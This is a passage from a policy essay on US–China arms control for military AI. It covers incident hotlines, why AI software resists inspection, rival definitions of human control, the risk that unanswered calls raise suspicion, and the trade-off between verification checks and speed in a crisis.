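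Sisson divides incidents into accidents or unexpected behaviour in AI research, and deliberate attacks that use AI. A decision-support error does not fit easily into either group. If the neighbour's software wrongly reports that the launchers have dispersed to fire, and she arms her aircraft, nobody has lost control of an AI system or launched an attack. She also can't report an error she doesn't know about. The channel would help her only if she could also use it to ask questions, such as where the launchers went. Sisson thinks communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems.

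An honest explanation can also reveal a weakness. If a military admits that its air-defence software mistook a patrol plane for a missile, its rival learns something about how to confuse that software. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in times of tension, but that its survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Agreeing on a short form of explanation could help. A government would say what happened and that it was unintended, and leave the technical cause for later.

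### Promises nobody can inspect

Nuclear arms control has relied on things that inspectors can measure. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give the example of two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring their neutron emissions, because their warheads were arranged differently. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable test. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

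A better test would solve only part of the problem. A government could show inspectors one version of its software and install another the next day. It would also have good reason to refuse inspection, because anyone who can examine a targeting model can look for camouflage that defeats it.

This is a strong objection to a treaty that limits what military software can do. It is weaker against confidence-building measures, which CNAS describes as steps to build trust and prevent inadvertent war, usually through transparency, notification and monitoring. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea between the United States and the Soviet Union barred their ships from simulating attacks by aiming weapons at each other. Neither navy needed to inspect the other's ships, because each captain could see what the other did. A similar agreement could set how close an uncrewed vessel may come to a foreign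 warship. Both sides could see whether the vessel kept its distance without knowing anything about its code.

CSET's 2023 brief also proposes restraint in operations that target an adversary's AI where the risk of escalation is significant. For example, each side could promise not to tamper with software that serves the other's nuclear forces. This would make both accidental and deliberate escalation to a wider war less likely without slowing decisions, though each side would give up a possible advantage. Compliance would be hard to verify because intruders hide their activity, and a victim that found an intrusion might be unable to prove who was responsible.

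### Two meanings of human control

The experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks had to write separate American and Chinese lists of definitions so that each side could understand what the other meant, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that they had not completed a shared glossary, and that "meaningful human control" was a Chinese term with no counterpart on the American list. The Pentagon's directive refers to human judgement, which can mean something different. A commander exercises judgement when she decides in the morning that a system may fire at any launcher in a certain area, but it is open to dispute whether she still controls the strike it makes that afternoon.

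Bessent's wording has the same difficulty. People were involved throughout the targeting of the school in Minab, so that strike would have satisfied a rule that requires only human involvement. The word "major" would also cause arguments, because one side may consider jamming a radar minor while the other sees it as the start of an attack. The governments could avoid some of these problems by agreeing on what the responsible person must have, for example enough time to check and at least one piece of evidence that the software did not select. They would then be promising the same thing, although they still could not inspect each other's headquarters.

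### Calls that nobody answers

China has refused to talk at tense moments before. On 4 February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined, and its defence ministry later said that Washington had not created a suitable atmosphere. A new channel could fail in the same way, because the equipment was not the problem.

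A call that nobody answers can also change what the caller believes. Suppose the neighbour's leader puts the chance of an attack at 20 percent and asks the rival where its launchers are. Suppose also that a government planning an attack would give an answer that proves true when checked only 10 percent of the time. The table compares a rival that usually answers such questions when its plans are peaceful with one that seldom does.

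| | Peaceful rival would give a good answer 70% of the time | Peaceful rival would give a good answer 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack after a good answer | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of attack after no good answer | 43% | 24% |

If a rival that usually answers stays silent, the leader's estimate more than doubles. The estimate hardly changes if the rival seldom answers, but such a channel rarely helps. A reliable channel is worth more, but it becomes dangerous if one side stops answering for political reasons, as Beijing did in 2023.

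The governments could reduce this danger by using the channel every day for routine messages, so that both notice a broken line before a crisis. They could also let duty officers confirm simple facts without asking their leaders first. This may be harder for Beijing because the PLA's command is so centralised. If a duty officer has to wait six hours for permission to say that a building is a repair shed, the other side would have difficulty telling the delay from a refusal to talk.

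### The fear of losing speed

Both governments worry that caution will help the other. On 30 September 2026, five days after the White House announced the incident channel, Defense Secretary Hegseth created a new command for autonomous warfare. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. VOA cites Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. He thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support.

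The objection has little force against safeguards that a military would want even if its rival did nothing. On the earlier figures for a fast rival, a label that takes a minute to add is worth the delay if it lowers the chance of acting on a false picture by more than 0.2 percentage points. Testing, training and preparing a fallback take no time during a crisis. They cost money and delay new systems, but fielding a system sooner gives little advantage if it fails in battle.

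An agreement matters for checks of intermediate value. Suppose a ten-minute check cuts the chance of error by 1.5 points. Against a fast rival that does not wait, the delay does as much harm as a 2-point increase in the chance of error, so the staff is better off skipping the check. If the rival makes the same check, the harm from delay falls to 1 point and both sides gain. But neither side can see whether the other waits, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. The lack of verification does the most damage in these cases. The two governments can still protect such checks by removing some of the reasons for hurry, for example by keeping their forces further apart in a crisis, which satellites can confirm.
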